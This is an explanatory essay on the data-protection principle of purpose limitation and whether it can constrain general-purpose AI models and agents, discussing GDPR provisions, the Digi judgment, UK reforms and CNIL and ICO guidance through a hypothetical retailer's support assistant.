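# Purpose limitation as a model for limiting general-purpose AI systems

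## What purpose limitation is and what makes an AI system general-purpose

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must state why, and it may not later use the information in ways incompatible with that purpose. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel must justify any later use of the address for something quite different. The rule is best known from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* also lists versions in the laws of South Africa, China and California.

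A general-purpose AI model is built for many uses rather than one stated purpose. Developers train it on text and images from many sources, then sell access to it on the strength of its range. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer customer complaints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies purpose limitation as one of the two GDPR principles most often in tension with AI practice, because developers assemble training data for purposes that nobody specified when the data were collected. The other is data minimisation, the rule against holding more data than the purpose needs. The difficulty continues after training. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that when AI agents carry out actions such as placing orders or sending messages, it is hard to specify in advance which personal data they will process and why.

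Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about whether purpose limitation, or something modelled on it, can limit what general-purpose AI systems do and what people use them for. They disagree partly because they apply the word "purpose" to different things.

### Where the rule comes from

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed a code of five principles for computerised files about people. These were the origin of what are now called the Fair Information Practice Principles. No record system should be secret. People should be able to find out what information a record holds about them and how organisations use it, and they should be able to correct it. Organisations should keep their data reliable and take precautions against misuse. The fifth principle, an early form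 of purpose limitation, is that people must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

The committee's detailed requirements limited permissible use to "the stated purposes of the system as reasonably understood by the individual". That wording makes it hard for an organisation to defend an unexpected use by interpreting its own notice broadly.

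The committee worried that personal data would drift from the purpose it was collected for. The Social Security number was becoming an all-purpose identifier, which made it easier to match one person's records across unrelated files. Details that somebody gave to get a licence or a benefit could end up in an investigator's dossier, and after that neither the person nor the new holder could know how they might be used. The committee considered break-ins by outsiders a lesser problem than insiders who were authorised to open a file but did so for the wrong reason. It also saw why organisations were under pressure to use data more. An organisation that had paid for a computer often had spare machine time, and its data-processing staff stood to gain from any increase in data use, however little the use was worth.

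In 1973, though, cost also helped prevent the reuse of data that the rule was meant to restrict. Few organisations, and probably none outside government, could afford to compile dossiers from unrelated systems. Programming a computer to do anything complicated took a great deal of money and expertise, and the HEW committee saw no evidence that anyone could build a computer able to take over tasks it had not been specifically programmed to do. Using old data for a new purpose therefore usually required a budget and a decision. With a general-purpose model, it may require only one typed sentence, without the practical obstacles that the rule's first drafters could take for granted.

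According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the United States applied the principles seriously only to government files and credit reporting, while Europe extended them to both companies and public bodies. The EU adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 and wrote the idea into its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000. The Charter became binding in 2009. Article 8(2) requires personal data to be processed fairly, "for specified purposes" and on a legitimate basis, such as consent. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights publishes the official explanation alongside the text in *Article 8*, which traces the provision to the 1995 Directive and a 1981 Council of Europe convention, among other sources.

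The current rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a manner incompatible with them. The first requirement is purpose specification, and the second limits changes of use. The original American principle of 1973 required the person's consent for any new use, whereas the GDPR's limit depends on whether the new use is compatible with the old one, and the regulation includes a test for this. Article 5(1)(b) also treats further use for public-interest archiving, research and statistics as compatible, provided safeguards are in place.

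### People, data, models and systems

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* gives a name, a home address and an email address as examples. A customer's order history is also personal data, but the total number of jumpers a shop sold last week is not.

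The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A retailer that decides to keep customers' messages to handle complaints is the controller of those messages. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a hosting company that stores the messages on the retailer's instructions. The distinction depends on who decides the purpose, so a hosting company that starts using the messages for its own purposes may become a controller.

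A second EU law, the AI Act, regulates AI largely as a product and has its own vocabulary. Its definitions, listed on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, distinguish models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, and the language model underneath it is a general-purpose model. In its guidance on the Act, the Commission explains that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the Act covers agents without a separate category for them.

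Both definitions are based on capability, so a model is general-purpose because of what it can do, regardless of how its developer markets it. If a company uses a general-purpose model to run a help page for parcel deliveries, the model is still general-purpose. Whether the help page is itself a general-purpose system depends on how much of the model's range of capabilities the company leaves available to users.

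The AI Act also divides responsibility differently from the GDPR. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A software company that sells a support assistant is a provider, a retailer that puts the assistant on its website is a deployer, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan their own holiday is neither.

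These roles apply in addition to those in the GDPR, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves in force, with narrow exceptions. A retailer can therefore be a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR for the same assistant. In a January 2026 report, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, took the position that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

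### Three things that can have a purpose

The GDPR attaches purposes to data. An organisation must specify the purpose by the time it collects the data, and that purpose continues to restrict what anyone may do with the data. Computer scientists have built the same idea into databases. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes purpose-based access control, in which a database labels each item with the purposes for which it may and may not be used, and the software checks or rewrites queries accordingly.

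A trained model can also have a declared purpose. Training turns data into numerical parameters, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe that lawyers do not commonly regard as personal data. If the parameters are not personal data, the GDPR does not prevent a developer from selling or sharing the model for a new use. That use may affect people who never appeared in the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the declared purpose to stay with the model when it is sold or shared.

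A purpose can also belong to a particular use or action. The use may be as broad as the job for which a provider sells a product, which is roughly what the AI Act means by "intended purpose", or as narrow as a single email. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) gives the reason for defining purposes this narrowly. An agent decides during a conversation which tools to call and what to disclose, so the same installation can comply with the GDPR in one conversation and breach it in the next, with no change to its code, its instructions or the model's parameters.

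Keeping to a purpose at one of these levels does not guarantee it at another. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a mechanism that checks whether a user's request justifies a given action by the agent, but states that passing this check does not prove that every later use of the data the action returns will respect a privacy purpose. Well-labelled data can also feed a model that somebody then uses for something else. Much of the dispute over purpose limitation for AI is about which of the three levels a legislator or an engineer should try to bind, and at least some objections to binding one level do not apply to binding another.

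### A retailer's assistant

Suppose an AI company supplies an online retailer with an assistant built on a general-purpose AI model. The retailer puts it on its website to answer customers' questions about their orders, such as where a parcel is, how to return a coat, or when a refund will arrive. To do this, the assistant needs names, email addresses and order numbers. The retailer also stores the chats.

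(a) **Fine-tuning.** The stored support chats are used to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The customers wrote in to get their parcels, but their messages now shape a model that may answer other people's questions, possibly for another business, long after the parcels have arrived.

(b) **Hiring.** A manager at the retailer pastes in job applications and asks the assistant to rank the candidates. The underlying model can do this, but it is a new use of the assistant, which the retailer brought in to talk about orders. The data, however, is arguably still being used for its original purpose, because the applicants sent their CVs to be considered for the job.

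(c) **Marketing.** The retailer lets the assistant act as an agent that can access customer accounts and send messages. After sorting out a late delivery, it emails the customer an offer on shoes, using the address already in the account and collecting no new data. If this departs from the original purpose, it does so in a single action. Kahani and colleagues use a very similar case, a shopping agent that looks up customers, places orders, issues refunds and can also send marketing emails.

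A rule that binds only data clearly applies to the fine-tuning case, but much less clearly to the hiring case. A rule about what the provider built the assistant for looks most promising for hiring, and a check on each action fits the marketing email best. These comparisons don't establish whether any of the three uses is or should be lawful.

### Five views and three disputes

Five views compete over how purpose limitation should apply to such systems.

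1. Data protection law can do the job as it stands, provided that organisations state real purposes, a condition behind the ICO's warning about purposes set "too broadly" in order to accommodate open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents.
2. The provider's declared purpose should decide which AI rules apply, so that, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the choice, the provider of an agent platform with unpredictable uses must either exclude the sensitive ones by contract and by technical means or design for the most demanding tier of rules it can foresee.
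3. A declared purpose should bind the trained model itself, which is the proposal of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier.
4. The law should relax purpose limitation for AI, a position with roots in the earlier debate over big data, where most contributors found the rule at odds with the hope of unexpected discoveries.
5. Software should enforce purposes while an agent is running, by comparing each action with a list of declared purposes before the action takes effect.

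The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a general-purpose system can have a stated purpose specific enough to exclude anything, and who should have the power to state it. The second is whether regulators, providers or the people affected can detect a departure from the declared purpose and ensure that it has consequences. The third is whether keeping to its purpose makes an AI system behave more safely, or only more predictably on paper.

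## How the GDPR tests a purpose and a change of purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate" but does not define these terms. The criteria for deciding when a new use is incompatible with the old purpose are in a separate provision, Article 6(4).

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) gives a detailed official reading of the adjectives. The Working Party was an advisory body of the EU's national data protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Board has since replaced it. Its opinions did not bind courts, and it wrote this one under the 1995 Directive, but most of the reasoning carries over to the GDPR because the Directive's core rule had the same wording.

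### Specified, explicit and legitimate

A purpose is specified if the controller has fixed it by the time of collection, in enough detail to tell which uses it covers and which it rules out. The Article 29 Working Party gave four examples that usually fail without further detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". The retailer's purpose of answering customers' questions about their orders would probably pass. It covers looking up a tracking number and rules out targeting advertisements, whereas "improving our services with AI" rules out very little.

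How much detail a controller must give depends on the setting. In one of the opinion's examples, an exclusive boutique posts a printed catalogue once a year to 200 customers. It is enough for the boutique to tell them that it will use their details only for the catalogue, will not share them, and will take anyone off the list on request. A large online shop that profiles customers across Europe has to explain how it processes their data and disclose the criteria behind the profiles. Longer notices are not always better, since a legalistic one may consist mostly of disclaimers. A controller may also group related operations under one heading, as when a benefits office checks a claimant's identity and eligibility while processing a claim. But the controller should not use a broad heading to cover uses only remotely related to the original purpose.

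Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, doubt that a controller can meet this standard just by naming model training or algorithmic optimisation as its purpose. People must be able to foresee the nature and extent of the processing, and they can learn little about either from the name of a technique. A customer who reads "We use your messages to train a model" can't tell whether the model will explain refunds or predict which customers would pay more.

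A purpose is explicit if the controller has expressed it so that everyone involved, from its own staff to its customers, understands it the same way. A privacy notice is one way to do this, but context is sometimes enough. The Article 29 Working Party thought that a small firm hired to install a heating system need not explain at length why it wants the customer's address, but should say so if it also plans to send advertisements. If the stated purpose doesn't match the actual one, the actual purpose has to be worked out from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

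For a purpose to be legitimate, the controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1): consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the controller's legitimate interests. The purpose must also comply with the rest of the law, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. The opinion describes a business that sends better coupons to customers with Asian surnames while telling all customers only that it may use loyalty-card data for marketing. That purpose is illegitimate because it discriminates, regardless of how vague the notice is.

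### What else depends on the purpose

The purpose a controller names determines what several of the GDPR's other principles require. Data minimisation limits the controller to the data needed for that purpose, and storage limitation lets it keep them in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The duty to correct or erase inaccurate data also depends on what the data are for. Transparency depends on the purpose too, because customers can object to a use, or take their business elsewhere, only if they know what the use is.

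A retailer that wants to answer questions about orders needs an order number but probably not a date of birth. Once the parcel has arrived and any dispute is over, it has little reason to keep the chat. If its purpose were to train better AI, almost any detail might be relevant, and there would be no obvious point at which it should delete the data. A vague purpose therefore weakens the limits on what data a company can collect and how long it can keep it, as well as the limits on reuse.

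### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) forbids incompatible use, which is less strict than requiring every new use to match the old one. The Article 29 Working Party took this double negative as a sign that legislators wanted some flexibility. A different purpose may be acceptable, and the controller has to decide case by case. Under Article 6(4) it must take account of five factors in particular:

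1. any link between the purposes for which it collected the data and the purposes of the intended new use;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they include criminal records or "special categories" such as health or religious belief;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for the people concerned;
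5. appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes).

The list of factors in Article 6(4) is open-ended and unweighted. The Working Party had proposed a similar list in 2013, which combined the nature of the data and the consequences into one factor. It was arguing against the Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR, which would have let a controller justify most incompatible uses by finding a new legal basis. The Working Party thought good safeguards could make up for a change of purpose, or for a purpose the controller had first described poorly, though not always.

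In one of the opinion's examples, an online shop delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. Using the customer's address and bank details for each delivery obviously fits the purpose. If the shop wants to email personalised offers for its dairy products, or to pass the customer's purchase history to a new organic butcher nearby, it has to weigh the factors for each use and may reach different answers. The opinion's example of obvious incompatibility is a shop that secretly gives bigger discounts to customers with Windows computers than to those with Apple computers.

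The Working Party also rejected a purely formal test, comparing the old statement of purpose with the new one, because controllers would respond by drafting broader statements. The test instead depends on how people understood the purpose in context. If a sign at an office entrance says the cameras are for security, an employer who uses the footage to check how often the receptionist steps out to smoke is probably using it for an incompatible purpose.

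The controller, as the organisation that wants to reuse the data, carries out this test itself. Article 6(4) does not require it to ask a regulator or the people whose data it holds beforehand. It must be able to demonstrate compliance afterwards, and a regulator or court may disagree with its conclusion.

An important question for AI is whether a compatible use of data needs its own legal basis. According to Recital 50, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, it needs none beyond the basis that allowed the collection. Funta and Kohlenz disagree, because Article 8(2) of the EU Charter requires both a specified purpose and a legitimate basis. In their view, a retailer that collected chats to perform a contract would need a separate legal basis to train a model on them.

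Another question is which purpose a new use should be compared with when the data have already been reused. Suppose a retailer uses support chats to train an assistant and later wants to use them to train a sales model. Funta and Kohlenz argue that the retailer must compare the sales model with the original purpose of answering customers, not with training the assistant. Otherwise it could reach almost any use through a series of small steps, each compatible with the one before.

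### When a controller can skip the test

Article 6(4) exempts a new use from the compatibility test if the person has consented to it. The consent has to be genuine and specific. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a photo-sharing site that promises users it will share their pictures only with people they choose. Two years later, it emails them to say that unless they remove their photos within 30 days, it will assume they agree to let it use the photos for any purpose. The Working Party thought this kind of consent was unlikely to justify the change. Valid consent doesn't exempt a controller from the rest of the regulation. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the Article 5 principles still apply, so the controller must limit what it holds and for how long. Funta and Kohlenz consider consent badly suited to machine learning because a company exploring data for unknown correlations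 can't tell people in advance what it will find.

The test also does not apply if the new use is based on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives, such as national security or the prevention of crime. This exception is unlikely to cover a company that wants to improve its marketing.

The presumption in Article 5(1)(b) is more promising for AI developers. It treats archiving, research and statistics as compatible uses if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89(1). Under the Directive, the Working Party insisted that the equivalent provision was not a general exemption and that the controller still had to weigh all the circumstances. Funta and Kohlenz read the GDPR's version as a binding classification that removes the compatibility test. But they conclude that it rarely covers machine learning in sales, because recommendation engines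 and targeted advertising are meant to influence individual customers, not to produce general knowledge.

The case for treating training as statistics is a little stronger. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that commercial analysis could count as statistical. It thought a new use was more likely to be compatible if the organisation was looking for trends and did not use the data in decisions about the individuals concerned, an arrangement it called functional separation. An AI developer could argue that training extracts patterns from thousands of chats and that no one involved is interested in any one customer. That argument is more convincing for a model that learns how to word an apology than for one that learns which customers to target.

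### Reusing customer data in *Digi*

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a change of use in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, and it kept the copy after fixing the fault. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to personal data on around 322,000 people and told the company, sending one line of the test database as evidence. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping the database for nearly 18 months without a purpose. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the CJEU whether purpose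 limitation allows a controller to store data in a second database.

The CJEU held that anything a controller does with data after collecting them is "further" processing, including Digi's copying. But compatibility matters only if the purpose has changed. Digi argued that it had not, because it made the copy to guarantee access to subscribers' data until the errors were corrected. The regulator replied that the purpose was testing and repair, which is different from performing subscription contracts. The CJEU treated the purpose as testing and repair because the Hungarian court had presented the facts that way.

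Even so, the CJEU found a specific link between providing the service that customers had paid for and fixing errors in the subscriber database, because those errors could harm the service. Customers would also not be surprised that their provider fixed them. The file contained no evidence that the data were sensitive, that the copying had hurt anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the CJEU left those points for the Hungarian court to verify. Purpose limitation therefore did not prevent Digi from copying the data for a compatible purpose, but storage limitation did not allow it to keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs required, even if it had simply overlooked the deletion.

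According to the CJEU, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new use. This seems stricter than the balancing the Working Party described, in which safeguards can compensate for a change of purpose. If a close link is required, safeguards such as encryption cannot make an unrelated use compatible. The CJEU did not settle in *Digi* whether it is required, because the link there was easy to find.

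Funta and Kohlenz read a later judgment, *Meta Platforms* (2023), as confirming that advertising and profiling must stay closely connected to the context in which a company collected the data. But that case was mainly about whether Meta had a legal basis for personalised advertising, so it offers less direct guidance on compatibility than *Digi*.

### Training on the retailer's support chats

In the fine-tuning case, suppose the retailer told customers that it would use their support chats to deal with orders and complaints, and did not mention training. If the retailer uses the chats to fine-tune its own support assistant, it remains the controller, even if an outside company does the technical work on the retailer's instructions. If a vendor instead takes the chats to train a general-purpose model that it will sell to many businesses, the vendor is deciding the purpose, so it is a controller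 too, and the retailer has to justify handing the chats over. *Digi* concerned neither situation, so it offers guidance only by analogy.

The link between the purposes is reasonably close for the retailer's own assistant. The customers wanted help with their orders, and the retailer wants to provide that help more reliably. The link is looser than in *Digi*, though, where the repairs protected the service of the same subscribers whose data the company had copied. The retailer's customers have usually received their parcels by the time of training, and most of the benefit goes to other people. For the vendor's model there is hardly any link, because the vendor wants realistic conversation to improve a product that may never be used for questions about orders.

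Context also favours the retailer. People who complain to a shop may well expect it to learn from their complaint, even if they don't imagine it training a model on it. They probably have no relationship with the vendor and may never have heard of it. The Article 29 Working Party took an unnecessary transfer to another organisation seriously even when the purpose was good. In its example, a school passes pupils' contact details to a charity that teaches internet safety, when the school could itself have told the parents about the course.

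The nature of the data is initially the same in both versions. Most chats contain a name, an order number and a complaint, but customers write freely, and a request to return a coat may mention a pregnancy or an operation. The retailer knows its own products and can guess where such details will appear. A vendor that pools chats from many clients, perhaps including pharmacies, will have more sensitive material and less idea of where it is.

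The biggest difference is in the consequences. An assistant limited to orders can do limited damage, and the main risk is that it repeats something from one customer's chat to another customer. The Working Party considered a new use less likely to be compatible the more negative or *uncertain* its impact. The vendor of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, so this uncertainty is hard to avoid. The model's generality therefore counts against the vendor, even though it is the main commercial attraction.

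Both companies could add safeguards, such as stripping out names and order numbers, excluding chats that mention health, and testing whether the finished model repeats passages from its training data. The retailer can also put a notice in the chat window and let customers opt out before it uses their messages. The vendor would have to rely on the retailer to do this, and once it has distributed the model, it may struggle to undo the training for someone who objects later.

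Taken together, the factors make fine-tuning the retailer's own assistant plausibly compatible, provided that the retailer tells customers and cleans the data first. Training the vendor's general model on the data would probably not be allowed unless the customers consent or the data are effectively anonymous. The retailer would also have to delete its training copy when it no longer needs it. Otherwise it could breach storage limitation, as Digi did, even though it was entitled to make the copy.

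If the retailer had announced the training before the first chat, training its assistant would be one of the original purposes, and there would be no change of purpose to test. The retailer would still need a specific description of that purpose, a legal basis and a reason for each kind of data it used. A company that plans ahead can therefore avoid the compatibility test, and the limits on how it uses the data then depend mainly on how specific its stated purpose has to be.

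### The UK's different baseline

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended its version. Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now measures compatibility against "the purposes for which the controller collected the data", whether the data came "from the data subject or otherwise". The change has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath's *data use and access act 2025*. Under a literal reading, a vendor that obtains chats from a retailer has also collected them, for its own purpose of training, and its later uses would be measured against that purpose. The retailer would still have to justify handing over the chats. Funta and Kohlenz, however, read EU law as always requiring a comparison with the purpose of the original collection.

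As drafted in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the UK's new Article 8A keeps the five factors and adds a list of uses that count as compatible without weighing those factors. Some of these uses are in a new Annex 2, which covers matters such as emergencies, crime and taxation. A controller that meets an Annex 2 condition needs no other law authorising the use. If it originally relied on consent, it must first consider whether it could reasonably ask for consent again. None of the Annex 2 conditions is about training commercial AI models.

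A vendor would therefore probably turn to the research presumption. According to the official notes to the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, research may be privately funded and commercial, as long as it "can reasonably be described as scientific". Developing a new training method might qualify, but routine fine-tuning on refund queries looks more like product maintenance. The Act's definition of statistics is stricter, because the results must be aggregate, non-personal data and the controller must not use them for decisions about a particular person.

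Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined*, a law firm's commentary on the ICO's March 2026 guidance about reuse, describes a shift from "risk-averse minimisation" towards a more structured framework for reuse. But under the Act, compatibility alone does not make processing lawful, so a UK controller cannot treat a successful compatibility test as its legal basis. The EU is still negotiating its own amendments to the GDPR.

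### Where the rule stops

Purpose limitation covers only personal data, so it no longer applies once data are effectively anonymised. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a phone company that lets a transport department use location data to find roads where drivers speed. Few customers would expect this use, but it is acceptable because the company effectively anonymises the data before sharing them and checks that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal.

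Support chats are harder to anonymise than traffic speeds. If a customer complains that her wedding dress arrived torn two days before a ceremony in a named village, her neighbours could still easily recognise her after her name and order number are removed. The chat remains personal data as long as somebody could reasonably identify her from it. The Working Party warned of a large grey area in which a controller believes that a dataset is anonymous but a motivated outsider can still identify some of the people in it. But if anonymisation succeeds, Article 5(1)(b) no longer restricts what the vendor trains on the chats or to whom it sells the result.

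The rule also governs the processing of personal data, not a system's behaviour as such. If the retailer's assistant gives the wrong deadline for returning a coat, or helps a visitor with chemistry homework, it may be failing at its job or doing something it was never meant to do, but neither is in itself an incompatible use of anyone's data. The hiring case may not involve an incompatible use either, since the Working Party regarded it as self-explanatory that an employer will use a CV to assess a candidate for the current vacancy. The marketing email does use the customer's address for a new purpose, so the retailer has to apply the compatibility test.

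## First view: data protection law can be applied to general-purpose AI as it stands

Purpose limitation applies to each processing operation, and training a model is a different operation from using it. Regulators who think the law needs no amendment rely on that distinction. Under the GDPR, the developer of a general-purpose model has to state why it is processing the training data, but it doesn't have to list everything people will later do with the model, which it couldn't do anyway. A company that later builds the model into a product has to state why it is processing its own customers' data. No single purpose has to cover the model's whole life if every organisation in the chain states one for its own stage.

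In the retailer example, the AI company needs one purpose for gathering text from the web and another for training the model on it. The retailer needs a separate purpose for the assistant, which in this case is answering customers' questions about their orders. That purpose determines how a customer's address may be used, and the retailer can word it narrowly even though the underlying model has many other uses.

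The approach needs no new legislation or legal definition of AI, because each stage has a controller whose purpose sets the limits, as it would for a mailing list. According to the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), some respondents argued that data protection law should not complicate the development of generative AI. The ICO answered that the law contains no "AI exemption".

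### What France's regulator accepts as a purpose

CNIL, the French data protection regulator, has published guidance on wording the purpose of a training dataset. This is easiest when the developer already knows what the system is for. CNIL's example is an organisation that collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures crowding. The purpose of the training follows from the purpose of the use, so if the purpose of the use is specific enough, the purpose of the training is too. Training and use remain separate operations, each with its own legal basis, notice and retention period. A developer with several definite uses in mind can state them all.

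The developer of a general-purpose model has no definite use to refer to. CNIL asks it for two things instead. It must name the type of system, in terms that the people whose data it uses can understand, and it must list the capabilities that are technically feasible and that it can reasonably foresee. CNIL gives examples of wordings that pass and fail:

| Stated purpose: to develop... | Specific enough? | Why |
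|---|---|---|
| a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, translate, summarise, classify text, and so on | Yes | Names the type and the capabilities |
| a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and their language, age, gender, and so on | Yes | Names the type and the capabilities |
| a generative AI model | No | Names no capabilities |
| and improve an AI system | No | Names neither |
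| a model to identify a person's age | No | Does not name the type |

CNIL is checking how much people can learn about the model from the wording, so a model with many intrusive uses can pass if its developer describes them well. Of the two wordings about age, CNIL rejected the one that describes a model with a single function and accepted the one that describes a model with that same function, the ability to recognise who is speaking, and an open-ended list of further abilities.

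CNIL recommends, as good practice, that developers go further and name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those that would make a system high-risk under the AI Act. It also recommends that they describe the conditions of use, such as whether they will release the model openly or offer it as a hosted service, and state what they have designed the system not to do. For example, a language model might handle only texts as short as social media posts, or a vision system might be too slow for real-time detection. Stating these limits is the most likely of the three to rule out any uses, but it is optional.

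Scientific researchers may state their purposes less precisely at the start, because they often can't know where the work will lead. To qualify, a company without public funding must in principle do work that is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and capable of producing results that others can reproduce or transfer. That would be difficult to show for routine training of a commercial model.

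### The ICO's separate purposes

The ICO consulted on purpose limitation in generative AI from 26 February to 12 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* separates three purposes: collecting data (for instance, building a repository of text from the web), developing a model, and developing an application based on the model. They stay separate even if one company does all three. Without this separation, the ICO argued, the company cannot judge whether it needs particular data, whether its use of them is lawful, or whether the people concerned would expect it.

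A purpose must be detailed enough to explain why and how an organisation uses personal data. The explanation must be clear to the developer itself, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished application handles, and the ICO. The ICO thought that a developer relying on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would probably struggle to show why it needs a given type of personal data, or why its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

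The ICO stopped short of calling such a purpose unlawful, and it accepted that purposes are harder to define early in a model's development than close to deployment. It asked developers at the early stages to consider what functions the model will have and what types of deployment could result. This is similar to CNIL's list of capabilities, but adds likely uses.

Good datasets are expensive, so developers reuse them. The ICO also says that before training a second model on the same data, a developer must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the data. The ICO treats what people reasonably expected when processing began as a key factor. A developer with a direct relationship to those people may find the assessment easier. A developer without one can try to inform them through publicity campaigns and prominent notices, or reduce the consequences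 for them by anonymising the data.

How much this restricts reuse depends on the original purpose. A company that collected recordings to build a dictation tool would have to justify later using them to identify speakers. But if a company collected text to train a language model with many capabilities, using that text to train later versions arguably serves the same purpose.

The ICO kept its position on purpose limitation in December 2024, after hearing from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. It added that people don't necessarily expect a practice just because it is common in the industry, particularly when a developer trains on information that someone provided years earlier for another purpose. Some developers had said they used licences and terms of use to make sure that deployers comply. The ICO said these developers would have to show that the terms contain effective data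 protection requirements and that deployers meet them.

### Whether the first stage excludes anything

The main objection to the regulators' view is that a purpose such as "developing a general-purpose model" excludes almost nothing, even in CNIL's longer form. All three of the retailer's disputed uses fit within the wording CNIL accepts for a language model. Answering questions covers the support assistant trained on old chats, classifying text arguably covers the ranking of job applicants, and writing emails covers the offer on shoes. The wording excludes some uses, such as generating video, but a language model can't do most of these anyway. It also does little for data minimisation, since almost any text could help a model meant to write, translate and summarise.

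*Comments to the ICO on Generative AI* (Bhatti, 2024), a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, also accepted that the uses of a general-purpose model are unknown by definition. But it concluded that the ICO should therefore apply purpose limitation only to organisations that fine-tune models for deployment.

The regulators reply that the main limit applies at deployment, when somebody knows what the system is for, rather than at the first stage. CNIL expects the developer of a general-purpose system to remind its users that they must define their own purpose as precisely as possible, and the ICO expects more detail from whoever builds an application. In practice this is fairly close to what Bhatti proposed, except that the regulators also require the developer to describe the model, justify its data and reassess the data before reuse.

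The reply is fairly convincing for the retailer, whose stated purpose is narrow. The retailer is also better placed than the AI company to know what its customers expect.

This argument is less convincing for people whose data was used in training. The retailer's narrow purpose protects customers who talk to its assistant, but it doesn't protect a woman whose old forum posts helped train the underlying model, because the same model also serves every other business that buys access to it. Her protection depends on the first stage, where the purpose is broadest.

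The reply also assumes that deployment has a narrow purpose, but often it doesn't. The ICO itself listed, among the possible products of a single model, a general-purpose application for brainstorming, customer emails and legal contracts. The company that runs such a chat assistant can say little more about its purpose than that it responds to whatever users ask. The GDPR does not apply to what private individuals do with the assistant in a purely personal or household capacity, though it still applies to the company. When a request involves no personal data, purpose limitation does not apply to it at any stage.

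### What carries over from training to deployment

If each stage has its own purpose, it matters whether a fault in the first stage affects the second. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB did not analyse the compatibility test, but noted that it may be relevant to developing and deploying models and left national regulators to assess when it applies. The ICO treats development and deployment as always having different purposes, while the EDPB's view is that this depends on the case.

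Purpose comes into the opinion mainly through legitimate interest, which the ICO regards as the only realistic legal basis for training on personal data scraped from the web. The test has three steps, and the breadth of a model's purpose matters in each:

1. The controller must have an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's example is developing a conversational agent to assist users. A plan to gather data now and find a product later would presumably fail.
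2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to pursue it. Regulators should look closely at whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, and the EDPB includes the model's potential further uses among the relevant circumstances.

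The example in the first step is hardly narrower than the purpose the ICO warned about, although an interest is not quite the same as a purpose. The third step, however, lets a regulator count a model's generality against its developer, because the more uses a model might have, the less likely people are to have foreseen them when they posted a photo or a comment.

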